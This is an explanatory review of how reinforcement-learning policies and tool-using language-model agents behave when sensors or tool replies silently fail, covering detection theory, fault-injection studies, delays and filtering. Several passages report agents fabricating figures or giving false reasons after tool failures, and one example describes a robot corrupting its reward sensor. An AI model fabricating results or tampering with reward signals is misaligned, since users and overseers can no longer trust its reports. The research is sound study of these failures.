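# How learned agents behave when their sensors or tools silently fail

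## What is silent degradation, and why is it hard to detect?

A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules. It may be a robot, a car, or a language model with access to a search engine and a database. It gets its information about its current surroundings through channels such as a camera, a speed sensor or the replies to database queries. Silent degradation happens when a channel becomes missing, wrong, incomplete or out of date and the agent gets no warning. For example, a camera may freeze on its last frame, or a database may ignore one condition of a query and still return a normal-looking number. The agent still has to act, and it may notice the fault and fall back on a safe action, or it may carry on with confidence.

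### Observation, policy, action

An agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action that changes something, and receives a new observation. The learned rule that chooses each action based on what the agent has observed so far is called its policy. For example, a warehouse robot's policy might be a neural network that takes in a depth image and a set of wheel speeds and outputs a motor command, many times a second. Such policies often come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

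A language-model agent runs the same loop in text. Suppose a user asks for the balance of a bank account. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The model cannot run the request itself, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs it and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. Many replies wrap the data in a response envelope, a few fields that report on the call itself, such as a status of "ok" or "error". The model then calls another tool or answers the user.

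Neither agent has access to the whole state of the world. The robot's camera covers only what is in front of it, and the model gets one record out of millions. This is called partial observability, and it means that the same observation can fit more than one true state. The standard mathematical treatment gives the agent a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given everything observed so far. Each observation shifts the belief towards the states that made that observation likely. If a robot could be in either of two similar corridors and passes a fire extinguisher that hangs in only one of them, it should move most of its probability to that corridor.

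This update needs a model of the channel, meaning how likely each reading is in each state, and silent degradation makes that model wrong. If the model doesn't include the possibility that the camera has frozen, the agent counts every repeat of the frozen frame as new evidence and becomes more and more certain of the wrong corridor. In principle, the agent can avoid this by treating the channel's health as another unknown part of the state, but many learned policies keep no explicit belief. They rely on whatever substitute they learned to keep in memory, and if the channels always worked during training, the policy was never rewarded for doubting them.

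### Sorting the faults

Engineers had terms for these failures long before anyone needed them for learned agents. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates failures of content, where the information is wrong, from failures of timing, where it comes too early or too late. It also separates signalled failures, where a checking mechanism raises a warning, from unsignalled ones. The checking mechanism can itself fail by missing a real failure or raising a false alarm. Studies of learned agents use various labels, but most of the failures they introduce can be described by content, duration and visibility.

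The most familiar way to classify silent failures is by what is wrong with the content of the reply. A reply can be missing, as when a field comes back empty, or corrupted, as when another value replaces the right one. It can be truncated. In a test in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. A reply can also be stale. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replaced India's current population of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Or a reply can be a correct answer to a different question. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) studies a fault of this sort by putting a valid but wrong argument into the call.

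Whether a retry helps depends on how long the fault lasts. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transient faults, which affect only the first call, from permanent ones, which force the agent to find another route or stop. A retry fixes a transient fault, provided the agent has some reason to retry. Retrying can do harm when the tool's output is permanently corrupted, because the second call returns the same wrong number and the agreement looks like confirmation.

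Visibility matters most for reading the evidence, and it has three classes.

| Class | Example | What gives the fault away |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled fault | The envelope carries the status "error" or reports a timeout | The channel's own report |
| Visibly unusable result | The status is "ok", but the balance field reads "[REDACTED]" | The content of the reply |
| Plausible wrong value | The status is "ok" and the balance is a normal-looking sum, but a false one | Nothing in the reply |

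Failures that papers call "silent", "quiet", "implicit" or "unsignalled" may belong to either of the last two rows, or be a mixture. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses eight failure types. Two report an error, and six return the status "ok". Most of those six give visibly unusable replies: a redacted value, garbage characters, or text that breaks off before the answer. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), the silent fault changes a number by 20 to 60 percent, drops an element from a list or replaces a field, and the reply keeps its normal type and shape.

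The two studies seem to disagree about whether a better prompt helps. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to declare whether retrieval had succeeded, and nearly all the dishonest answers disappeared. Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check each result against its expectations, and detection did not change. Much of the difference is probably due to how visible the failures were, though the prompts and models also differed. A model can truthfully declare a failure when a field reads "[REDACTED]", but it has much less evidence of one when the field holds a plausible number.

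Whether a wrong result looks plausible or visibly unusable also depends on what the agent already knows. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted search results about the chancellor of Germany to different degrees. One version named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, another gave the invented name Teslan Fengrave, and a third gave the number 11. All three are well-formed text, but only someone who follows German politics can catch the first.

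### Why closer inspection does not help

Let y be the reply an agent has just received. Write π for the chance, before reading it, that the channel is faulty. Write p(y) for the chance that a healthy channel would produce y, and q(y) for the chance that a faulty one would. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a fault after reading y:

P(fault | y) = πq(y) / [πq(y) + (1 − π)p(y)]

If π, the prior probability of a fault, is 2% and y is equally likely from a healthy and a faulty channel, p(y) and q(y) cancel. The probability of a fault stays at 2%, and the agent learns nothing about the channel from the reply. If y is 50 times as likely from a faulty channel as from a healthy one, the probability rises to (0.02 × 50) / (0.02 × 50 + 0.98), or about 50%. The ratio has to be about 930 for the probability to reach 95%.

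How strongly a reply y indicates a fault depends on the ratio q(y)/p(y), which compares how likely the reply is from a faulty service and from a healthy one. The visibility classes are roughly bands of that ratio. A working service almost never sends a server-error code, so receiving one is enough to conclude that there is a fault. A redacted field is also strong evidence, though some healthy systems redact on purpose. An empty result is weaker evidence than it looks, because healthy databases return one whenever nothing matches. For a plausible wrong value, the ratio is close to one, so the reply provides almost no evidence of a fault. Reasoning longer about the same reply cannot change that, because the reply does not contain the information needed to detect the fault.

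An agent can detect a silent fault by comparing the reply with information from outside it, such as a second source or a prediction. A thermometer reading of 21 °C is unremarkable alone, but that reading paired with 14 °C from the sensor beside it is very rare if both work. A single frame from a frozen camera looks ordinary, but an unchanged image is suspicious once the robot has driven half a metre. Language-model agents can make such predictions too. Kraishan's examples of replies that contradict them include a fuel level higher than the tank can hold and a list that was longer a moment ago.

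An agent whose prior π in effect assigns zero probability to a broken channel will never conclude that one is broken, because with π = 0 the formula returns zero for every y. Too much suspicion leads to false alarms. Suppose a check flags 90% of faulty replies and 5% of healthy ones. At π = 2%, only 27% of the flagged replies are actually faulty. The rest are false alarms, and each causes a delay, an extra query or a needless refusal.

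### How much independent evidence is enough

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this problem for the reward channel. Its running example is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper distinguishes the true reward of a state from the observed reward and links the two with a corruption function, which can differ from state to state.

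Their first theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret (its shortfall in true reward against the best policy in hindsight) is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead. The mirror world's corruption function undoes this flip, so both worlds produce the same observations and the agent behaves identically in both. The more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other, so no policy can do well in both. The robot, for example, can't tell whether its shower reading is false, or whether its reading for baking cakes is false and the shower really is good. The likelihood ratio between these two cases is again one, even after a lifetime of data.

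Limiting the amount of corruption does not ensure that an agent performs well. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with very few corrupt states in which even an agent that reasons correctly about the true reward has nearly the maximum possible regret. This happens because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no other evidence that could contradict a falsely high reading.

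An agent can sometimes work out the true rewards despite corrupt readings if it can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from a supervisor's evaluation. Suppose two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state gives corrupt readings. If each state reports only its own reward, and the reports are 0 and 1, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If each state reports both rewards, and both report (0, 1), the agent can be sure that (0, 1) is correct, because any other answer would require two corrupt states.

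By the general theorem, the agent can learn the whole reward function in a finite expected time if every state meets one of two conditions. Either the agent can observe the state's reward from at least one place known to be safe, or it can observe the reward from more than 2k places when at most k are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward. With k = 1, the agent needs at least three observations, because if it has only two and they disagree, it can tell that one is wrong but not which.

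The theorem covers rewards in small, idealised worlds, but its counting argument also applies to sensors and tools. The argument is most fragile at k, because faults can be related. Avižienis and colleagues describe related faults as those that have a common cause and tend to produce errors that a detection mechanism cannot tell apart. Three cameras behind one dirty windscreen, or three web pages that copied the same wrong figure, amount to one view. Everitt and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which corruption has no limit and an agent cannot distinguish an uncorrupted world from one that is consistently corrupt everywhere.

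### How often production services fail silently

The 2% above was only an illustration. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how commercial web services respond when a caller makes a reasonable mistake. In its opening example, a people-search service returned 28,417 people for the seniority "vp" within a company-size range, but zero for "vice_president" within the same range. When the query used "vp" but the range was typed with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service returned 160,884 people, exactly the number it returned with no range at all. Every reply reported success.

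Their method is a second source in the sense above, because it compares replies to find failures that no single reply would have shown. For each parameter, they compared a base query, the same query with a valid value added, and the same query with a slightly wrong value of the sort a language model might write. If the wrong value gave an empty result where the valid one did not, they recorded a silent empty. If the wrong value gave the same result as the base query, the service had ignored the filter, which they call a silent drop.

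They scored 219 such variants over 71 parameters and 27 vendors. Whether a call failed silently depended on how the documentation stated the rule. When the rule was machine-checkable, such as a formal list of allowed values, none of the 111 calls failed silently. When it appeared only in a sentence meant for human readers, 44 of 61 (72%) did. The gateway in front of the vendors can enforce only what the formal description contains, so it rejected 110 of the 111 calls that broke machine-checkable rules but let through the calls that broke prose-only rules. In a separate audit of 2,501 public interface descriptions, only 15.2% of parameters had any machine-checkable constraint, and 40.1% of the documents stated at least one rule in prose alone.

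Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models ordinary tasks on these services. In 12% of the runs that ended with zero rows, the model tried a different value, but none of those attempts recovered a real result. In 41%, the model told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Writing the allowed values into the formal description cut failures on the worst parameter from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

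They also found a failure their probe cannot detect. A car-listing service's documentation lists only the conditions "used" and "new", but the service also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and got back a plausible list of the wrong cars.

The 72% is a rate among deliberately mistaken queries, not all queries, so it is not an estimate of π. The sample is also far from random, because it covers only read-only services that cost at most two cents a call, all behind one intermediary company with which Li and colleagues are affiliated. They excluded 42 parameters whose valid values had no visible effect, which may have lowered the rate because some of those may have been silent drops. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi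 (2026) found at least one silent fault in 11 of 15 public research services, so the behaviour is not confined to that intermediary.

### Fault injection and the measures

Natural faults are rare, and when one occurs, nobody may know what the right value would have been. Most experiments therefore use fault injection, in which researchers deliberately break a channel at a known point and measure what the agent does. They might blank a robot's camera or delay its frames, or change a tool's reply before it reaches a language model. Mazumder and Lia record a clean run, then replay it with exactly one reply altered, so that the first divergence can be traced to the fault. Yang and colleagues rewrite only the part of the reply that bears on the answer. Kraishan injects the fault once, usually early in the run (the median was step 3, in tasks whose reference solutions take a median of 7 calls),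 and leaves the underlying environment intact.

An injected fault can also have no effect on a run. In Kraishan's study, the fault never fired in 226 of 1,920 trials because the agent did not make the call it targeted, and the analysis excludes those trials. Kaynar and colleagues keep such runs in their totals, along with 84 runs in which a truncation fault fired but had nothing to truncate, which makes their agents look somewhat more robust than they are. *SSCBench* (2026) also raises the issue of whether evidence against a false fact reaches the agent before the agent first relies on it. If no such evidence could have arrived in time, using the false fact is not obviously a mistake.

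Researchers usually measure degradation in reinforcement learning policies by the fall in return (the total reward over an episode). Studies of language-model agents need more measures.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Detection | The agent treats a result as a problem, in its words or its actions |
| Recovery | The agent still reaches the correct result or end state after a fault |
| Adoption rate | How often a corrupted tool result ends up in the agent's final answer |
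| Override rate | The adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool |
| Fabrication | Stating as fact a value that the available evidence does not support |
| Honest failure | Saying truthfully that the agent could not obtain the result |
| Abstention | Declining to answer or act because the evidence is not good enough |

The override rate is needed because adoption alone is ambiguous. People give models tools so that the models will use the output, and a model that doesn't know the answer itself can hardly do otherwise. Yang and colleagues count a question as one the model can answer if it gets at least two of three attempts right without the tool.

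If a bank-balance tool returns "#Zx!!", Sethi and colleagues would count a reply of "$4,182.30" as a fabrication, along with a reply that gives "#Zx!!" as the balance. They would count a reply saying that the account service returned an unreadable value as an honest failure. They would class "I am not able to access account balances" as dishonest too, because it gives a false reason for withholding the number. Kaynar and colleagues define these categories differently, so fabrication rates from the two papers are not comparable. Their fabrication category includes any wrong value the agent asserts, even the 32,000 total that an agent added up correctly from half a table, which is closer to adoption. Their honest failures include runs that produced no answer.

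Detection and recovery rates also need to be compared with rates from runs with no fault. In Kraishan's clean trials, agents reported a problem 26.8% of the time even though the call had succeeded. Two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of 60% after a fault may mean that the fault had almost no effect. Detection is also more subjective to measure than recovery, because it requires judging from the agent's words whether it noticed the fault. Kraishan's automated judge agreed with a human on 85.9% of trials, and only after the labels were reduced to yes or no.

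## What do reinforcement learning policies do when observations are missing, wrong or late?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning cannot report a problem in words, so only its actions can show whether a fault has affected it. It usually keeps acting as if the readings were correct.

### Why a policy keeps acting

A trained policy network is a fixed function that turns any numbers it receives into an action. If a dead sensor returns zero, that is still a valid input, so the network computes an action as usual. It also has no action for signaling that a sensor has failed. Designers could add one, such as stopping and calling for help, but a policy learns to use it only if training includes faults that make it worthwhile.

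Take a heating controller that reads a thermometer every ten minutes and sets a heater's power u between 0 (off) and 1 (full). Suppose training has left it with this rule:

u = 0.5 + 0.25 × (20 − reading), limited to the range 0 to 1

It is 5 °C outside, and the heater is holding the room at 20 °C when the thermometer sticks at zero. In each ten-minute step, the room loses 5% of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, and full power adds 1.5 °C. At 20 °C the loss is 0.75 °C, which half power exactly replaces.

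1. The formula gives 5.5, which the limit cuts to 1. The heater goes to full power, the right action for a freezing room.
2. The room warms to 20.75 °C. The reading is still zero, so the heater stays at full power and the room reaches 21.5 °C.
3. After an hour the room is at 24 °C, and after three hours at 29 °C. It levels off near 35 °C, where the heat loss matches the heater's full output.

The readings did contain evidence of the fault. With the heater off, this room can cool by at most 0.75 °C in ten minutes, but the reading fell by 20 °C. A room that really was at 0 °C would also have warmed by 1.75 °C in the first step at full power, but the reading did not show this. The rule uses only the current reading, so it cannot detect either discrepancy.

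Other faults leave less evidence. If the thermometer sticks at 20 °C, the heater stays at half power, which is harmless until the weather changes. If the outside temperature then falls to −5 °C, the room cools to 10 °C while the thermometer still reads 20 °C. If the thermometer instead reads two degrees low, the controller adds heat until the reading settles at 19.8 °C, with the room at 21.8 °C.

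### Missing readings

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) reports one early test of policies with blocked sensors, comparing two drivers in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. One was a deep neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the other was a short program that a search algorithm had written to imitate the network. The program consists of simple controllers that combine the current error, the sum of the last five errors and the latest change. Both drivers had 29 sensors available, but the program used only engine speed and distance from the centre line.

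Verma and colleagues blocked exactly those two sensors at random during the race, so that each returned either the correct reading or a null. That choice should have favoured the network, which had 27 other sensors to go on. These are the distances each driver covered before crashing:

| Track | Chance of blocking | Neural policy | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
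| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The program does far better, but it still crashes every time, and at 90% blocking it doesn't get far. When the sensors work, the network is faster. It laps the first track in 54 seconds and the second in 110, while the program takes 62 and 159.

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difference. The program's memory of five readings probably helps, because one null is then only part of what determines the action. The program also steers much more gently (the standard deviation of its steering on the first track was 0.13, against 0.60 for the network), so a bad reading has less effect on the car. It also drives more slowly, which leaves more time to recover. How a null is coded matters too. If it reaches the driver as zero, it is the same as a reading from a car exactly on the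 centre line, and this may be nearly right for a program that steers towards the centre.

*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) ran the imitation in the opposite direction, training a neural network to copy a rule-based controller that sets drug doses for a tumour. The network matched the controller when observations were clean. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 was added to the observations, the network's cure rate was 5%, and with any more noise it was zero. The rule-based controller still cured every case at 0.10 and 90% at 0.20. Matching a controller on clean inputs evidently does little to constrain how a network behaves on damaged ones.

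A partly missing image can make a robot arm fail much more often. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) tested policies that use a colour camera and a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point. Real depth images have holes where the measurement failed. When only 0.5% of the image was missing, the success rates of policies trained on complete depth images fell by between 3.6 and 10.1 percentage points, depending on the network that processed the image. With 64.3% missing, they fell by between 16.8 and 39.0 points. These policies learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, but once trained they are the same kind of fixed function as reinforcement learning policies.

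When depth images had holes at the same rate as the real camera's, two of the three policies did 14.2 and 27.1 points worse than a policy that had never had depth. The loss was greatest for the networks that took the most information from depth. Policies seem to learn during training how much to rely on a channel, and largely keep relying on it that much when it fails.

Losing a whole camera can do less harm if the policy gets a signal that the data are missing. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026), a navigation policy lost one depth camera partway through simulated runs. It still succeeded in 74% of runs when it started with two cameras, 85% with three and 92% with four. The policy's input includes a mask that marks which parts of the view have valid data, so it had a signal that the camera was lost. The figures show the benefit of spare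 cameras when the policy has that signal, and they don't apply to a camera that freezes while the mask still marks its data as valid.

### Late readings

A late reading is hard to spot because it was once correct. Suppose the heating controller's readings silently arrive an hour late. A room that starts at 19 °C overshoots to 21.7 °C because the controller is still responding to how cold the room was an hour ago. The temperature then falls to about 17.5 °C, and the swings keep growing until the heater alternates between off and full power.

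If the agent knows that every observation arrives d steps late, the standard remedy is to combine the last state it observed with the d actions it has taken since, and treat the combination as its current state. This makes the task an ordinary decision problem again, because the combination and the next action determine the probabilities of everything that follows. In the heating example, the controller would start from the temperature an hour ago and work forward through its last six settings to estimate the temperature now.

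The drawback is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the delay. With S states, A actions and a delay of d steps, there are S × A^d. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is 100 at a delay of one step, 12,500 at four steps and about 195 million at ten. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) showed that learning need not become exponentially harder, because the agent can estimate the one-step behaviour of the original problem and build the larger one from it. The paper's bound on regret grows only polynomially with the delay, where regret is the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that has the same delay. Computing the best policy from those estimates can still take exponential time.

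Even the best policy with delayed observations may earn less than one with current observations. If each action has a deterministic outcome, the agent can calculate the present state exactly and loses nothing. If outcomes are random, one more step of delay can cause a sudden loss. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which the initial state is random and stays fixed until step d + 1. Only that step has a reward, which the agent earns by choosing the action that fits the state. With a delay of d, the agent observes the initial state just in time and loses nothing, but with a delay of d + 1 it has to guess and loses half the reward on average.

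They designed that example to produce a sharp jump in loss, but a milder jump also appeared in their simulations, where a ten-step episode could earn at most 10. In a nearly deterministic world, the loss was 0.002 at the shortest of four delays and rose to 0.136, 0.208 and 0.212 as the delay grew. In a more random world, the losses were 0.007, 0.178, 0.323 and 0.328.

Observations that never arrive slow down learning in a different way. To learn what an action does, the agent has to see the state both before and after it. If each observation arrives independently with probability λ, it sees both with probability λ². The regret bound of Chen and colleagues for this case is proportional to

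⌈1 / −log(1 − λ²)⌉ × √(H³S²AK)

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term, where H is the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. The first factor is 1 when 90% of observations arrive, 4 when half do, and 100 when a tenth do. The bound still grows only with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent is told whenever an observation is missing. It says nothing about a channel that silently fills the gap with a zero or the previous reading.

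Deep networks lose far more performance to delay than the theory requires. In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, López and Cruz (2026) trained standard algorithms on eight simulated control tasks with delays from 0 to 16 steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC) was among the strongest without delay, but its performance dropped sharply with a four-step delay on the tasks they plotted. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) held up better. On HalfCheetah, a running task, SAC earned a reward of 5,283 without delay and PPO earned 1,942. On a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance over all the delays, SAC scored 0.034 and PPO scored 0.144. PPO had the higher average on six of the eight tasks, so the best policy without delay is a poor guide to the best one under delay.

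Adding recent actions to the input raised scores, as the theory predicts, but long delays remain hard. In *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025), a baseline with this larger input scored 66.1% on a simulated walking task at a delay of 4 steps, 51.6% at 8 and 14.0% at 16. Randomness in the environment makes delays more harmful here too. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) reports that when actions had predictable outcomes, performance dropped at first and then changed little as the delay grew, but it kept falling when noise was added to the actions.

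López and Cruz trained a separate policy for each delay, so their results are for policies that could adapt to the delay during training. A policy that is first exposed to a delay after training should do worse, because it treats an old state as the current one.

### Worst-case errors

An agent can learn the statistics of random faults. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead considers errors chosen by an adversary. In its state-adversarial decision process, each true state s has a set B(s) of permitted false readings, such as all those within the sensor's stated error. The adversary picks the reading from B(s) that most reduces the policy's reward. The policy acts on that reading, but the next state depends on the true state and the action. The usual model of partial observability can't represent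 this, because it fixes the probability of each reading in advance, while the adversary's choice depends on the policy.

A policy that is optimal with accurate readings can do worse than a random one when an adversary alters them. In a three-state example, the adversary swaps the readings so that the normally optimal policy picks the wrong action in every state and earns no reward. A random policy still earns some reward because it ignores the readings. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in some of these problems, no policy that uses only the current reading is best in every state, since protecting the agent in one state can mean doing worse in another.

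They also show that the loss is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false reading can cause. A policy that acts almost the same way on similar readings is therefore safe against small errors. But the bound is very loose. If future rewards are discounted by 1% per step and no reward exceeds 1, the constant is about 19,800, while the total reward can't exceed 100. The bound is then informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 0.5%.

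Their experiments show how far apart random and worst-case errors can be, even when both have the same maximum size. These are the average rewards of ordinary PPO policies on three simulated walking and hopping tasks:

| Task | No error | Random error | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random errors barely affect the policy here, probably because they push it in a different direction at each step and largely cancel out. The attack searches for the harmful direction at every step. A policy that passes a test with random noise may therefore still have serious weaknesses, though a natural fault is unlikely to trigger the worst of them.

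Neither column predicts the effect of a stuck sensor. Its error has a consistent direction, unlike random noise, and can be far larger than the small errors in this test. Enlarging B(s) to include every possible reading would cover the stuck sensor, but then the only safe policy would ignore its observations. Everitt and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they allowed unlimited corruption of the reward.

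### Does the policy's own confidence reveal the fault?

If a policy became less certain when its sensors failed, a simple monitor could watch for that. One candidate signal is action entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) proposed it because training should make a policy decisive in familiar states and leave it closer to random elsewhere. However, according to the paper, the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar states will most likely overlap in practice.

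Many policies don't provide even this signal. Some output a single action for each observation, so there is no spread to measure. The PPO policies that Zhang and colleagues describe do have a spread, but it is the same for every observation, so their entropy can't change when a sensor fails. Where entropy can vary, a fault may lower it instead of raising it. For example, if a thermometer sticks at zero, full power becomes the obvious choice for the heating controller, so its entropy may fall.

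The other candidate is the value estimate, a prediction of future reward. A second network, the critic, learns to make this prediction during training, and developers often discard it afterwards. Even if they keep it, it relies on the same readings as the policy. Zhang and colleagues point out, in discussing attacks, that the value computed from a false reading is the value of the false state, not of taking the resulting action in the true one. With the thermometer stuck at 20 °C, the estimate would stay at its maximum while the room cooled to 10 °C.

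Value estimates can also be badly wrong even when every sensor works. In the tumour study, a critic from a failed training run scored its own policy's action above the rule's action in 96% of the states along a course of treatment that cured the patient. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a related error exactly, for a critic that observed only part of the state and overestimated by a factor of fifteen how sharply value changes with that part.

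Disagreement between several critics is more promising, because they learn similar values for familiar states and tend to diverge on unfamiliar ones. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of measuring uncertainty and found that ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) were best at recognising unfamiliar conditions. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) used five critics for an agent that runs an electricity network. Their uncertainty rose in every unfamiliar setting. It also generally rose when an attacker who knew the model manipulated the sensors, but an attacker without that knowledge raised it only at some hours of the day. These results are consistent with a signal that measures unfamiliarity, which can miss a sensor stuck at a familiar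 value. For example, critics trained on thousands of rooms at 20 °C will still agree when a thermometer is stuck at that temperature.

Checks outside the policy can do better by comparing each new observation with a prediction. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested fifteen detectors on six tasks with four kinds of fault, including readings that drop to zero. None uses the policy's entropy or value estimate, so the study doesn't compare them directly with the policy's own confidence. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a faulty step above a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Measuring how unusual each observation is, ignoring what came before, scored 0.827. Disagreement among networks that predict the next state scored 0.864. Checking one network's prediction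 against the state that actually followed scored 0.911, and the best detector, which also averages its evidence over 20 steps, scored 0.958.

Even that detector would raise many false alarms. When set to catch 95% of faulty steps, it also flags 12.8% of clean ones. If 2% of steps were faulty, only about 13% of the flagged steps would actually be faulty. Tests can also overstate how well a detector works, because its score often drifts upwards during a normal episode, which makes a fault that starts late seem easy to detect. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find a fault in runs that had none, until Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty run with a clean run at the same moment.

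Delay is among the hardest faults to detect. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), an earlier test on a simulated moon landing, several detectors accurately identified corrupted observations, but delayed ones were still hard to detect. Each delayed observation shows a real state from a few steps earlier, so it looks normal on its own.

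## Which designs let reinforcement learning agents act through sensor loss?

A policy that maps the current reading directly to an action has no other information to use when the reading fails. Designers have tried adding an explicit state estimate, a memory of past readings, a learned model of the world, or a second kind of sensor with learned weighting between the two. Most of these designs keep an agent working when readings go missing. Far fewer help when a reading arrives on time but is wrong, and only some produce a signal that could be used to detect a sensor failure.

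### Tracking a belief

The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy readings. It keeps an estimate m and a variance v, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The standard deviation, the square root of v, is the typical size of the error.

Take a robot that drives down a corridor at 0.25 m per step. Wheel slip adds a variance of 0.01 m² per step, and the noise in its position sensor has a variance of 0.02 m². At each step the filter predicts, and then corrects the prediction with the reading z:

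Predict: m⁻ = m + 0.25 and v⁻ = v + 0.01

Correct: K = v⁻ / (v⁻ + 0.02), then m = m⁻ + K(z − m⁻) and v = (1 − K)v⁻

While the sensor works, the variance v settles at 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.10 m) and the gain K at 0.5, so the filter weights the prediction and the reading equally. If no reading arrives, the filter skips the correction and updates the estimate from the prediction alone, and v grows by 0.01 per step.

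Now suppose the sensor freezes at the starting position, 0 m, and the filter treats every repeat as a new reading. The table compares the two faults for a robot that moves exactly as commanded, and lists each estimate with the standard deviation the filter reports.

| Step | True position | Estimate, no reading | Estimate, frozen sensor | Test ratio, frozen sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 m | 0.25 ± 0.14 m | 0.13 ± 0.10 m | 1.56 |
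| 2 | 0.50 m | 0.50 ± 0.17 m | 0.19 ± 0.10 m | 3.52 |
| 3 | 0.75 m | 0.75 ± 0.20 m | 0.22 ± 0.10 m | 4.79 |
| 4 | 1.00 m | 1.00 ± 0.22 m | 0.23 ± 0.10 m | 5.49 |
| 5 | 1.25 m | 1.25 ± 0.24 m | 0.24 ± 0.10 m | 5.87 |

With no readings, the filter's uncertainty grows, as it should. When the sensor comes back at step 6, K is 0.78 instead of 0.5, so the new reading counts for more. With the frozen sensor, the estimate is a metre short after five steps, but the filter still reports a typical error of 0.10 m because the variance formulas don't include z. They depend only on the noise levels the designer entered and on whether a reading arrived, so a disagreement between reading and prediction can't raise the reported uncertainty.

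The filter can still use the disagreement between its predictions and the readings to detect the fault. The surprise is the reading minus the prediction, z − m⁻, and its expected variance is v⁻ + 0.02, which is 0.04 here. The last column of the table is the squared surprise divided by that variance. If the sensor works and the noise follows a normal distribution, this ratio exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a test can flag any reading whose ratio is higher. The frozen sensor fails this test at step 3. If the filter ignores flagged readings from then on, its error stays at the 0.31 m it accumulated during the first two steps.

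The test can miss a slow fault completely. At 0.15 m per step, the frozen readings hold the estimate back so much that the surprise levels off at 0.30 m and the ratio at 2.25, and the test therefore never flags the sensor, however far the robot drives. Adding up surprises over several steps helps, because those from a healthy sensor scatter around zero, while those from the frozen sensor are all in the same direction. Two consecutive surprises of 0.30 m give a combined ratio of 4.5.

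False alarms are also a problem, because a robot that ran the test ten times a second would get one every two seconds on average. A designer would therefore want to raise the threshold or require several flags in a row. A flag also doesn't show whether the reading or the prediction is wrong. If someone pushes the robot backwards, a correct reading fails the test, and a filter that ignores the reading will keep using a wrong prediction.

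### Remembering and filling in

A Kalman filter needs a designer to specify how the world moves and how noisy the sensors are. A recurrent neural network can learn a substitute for the filter from experience. At each step, the network combines the new observation with an internal state carried over from the previous step.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, tested a recurrent network on Atari games in which each frame had a 50% chance of being blank. They built it by replacing one layer of a deep Q-network, which estimates the future score of each possible action, with a recurrent layer. The new network received one frame at a time. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21 and a player has to know which way the ball is moving, it scored 12.1, while the network without recurrence scored −9.9.

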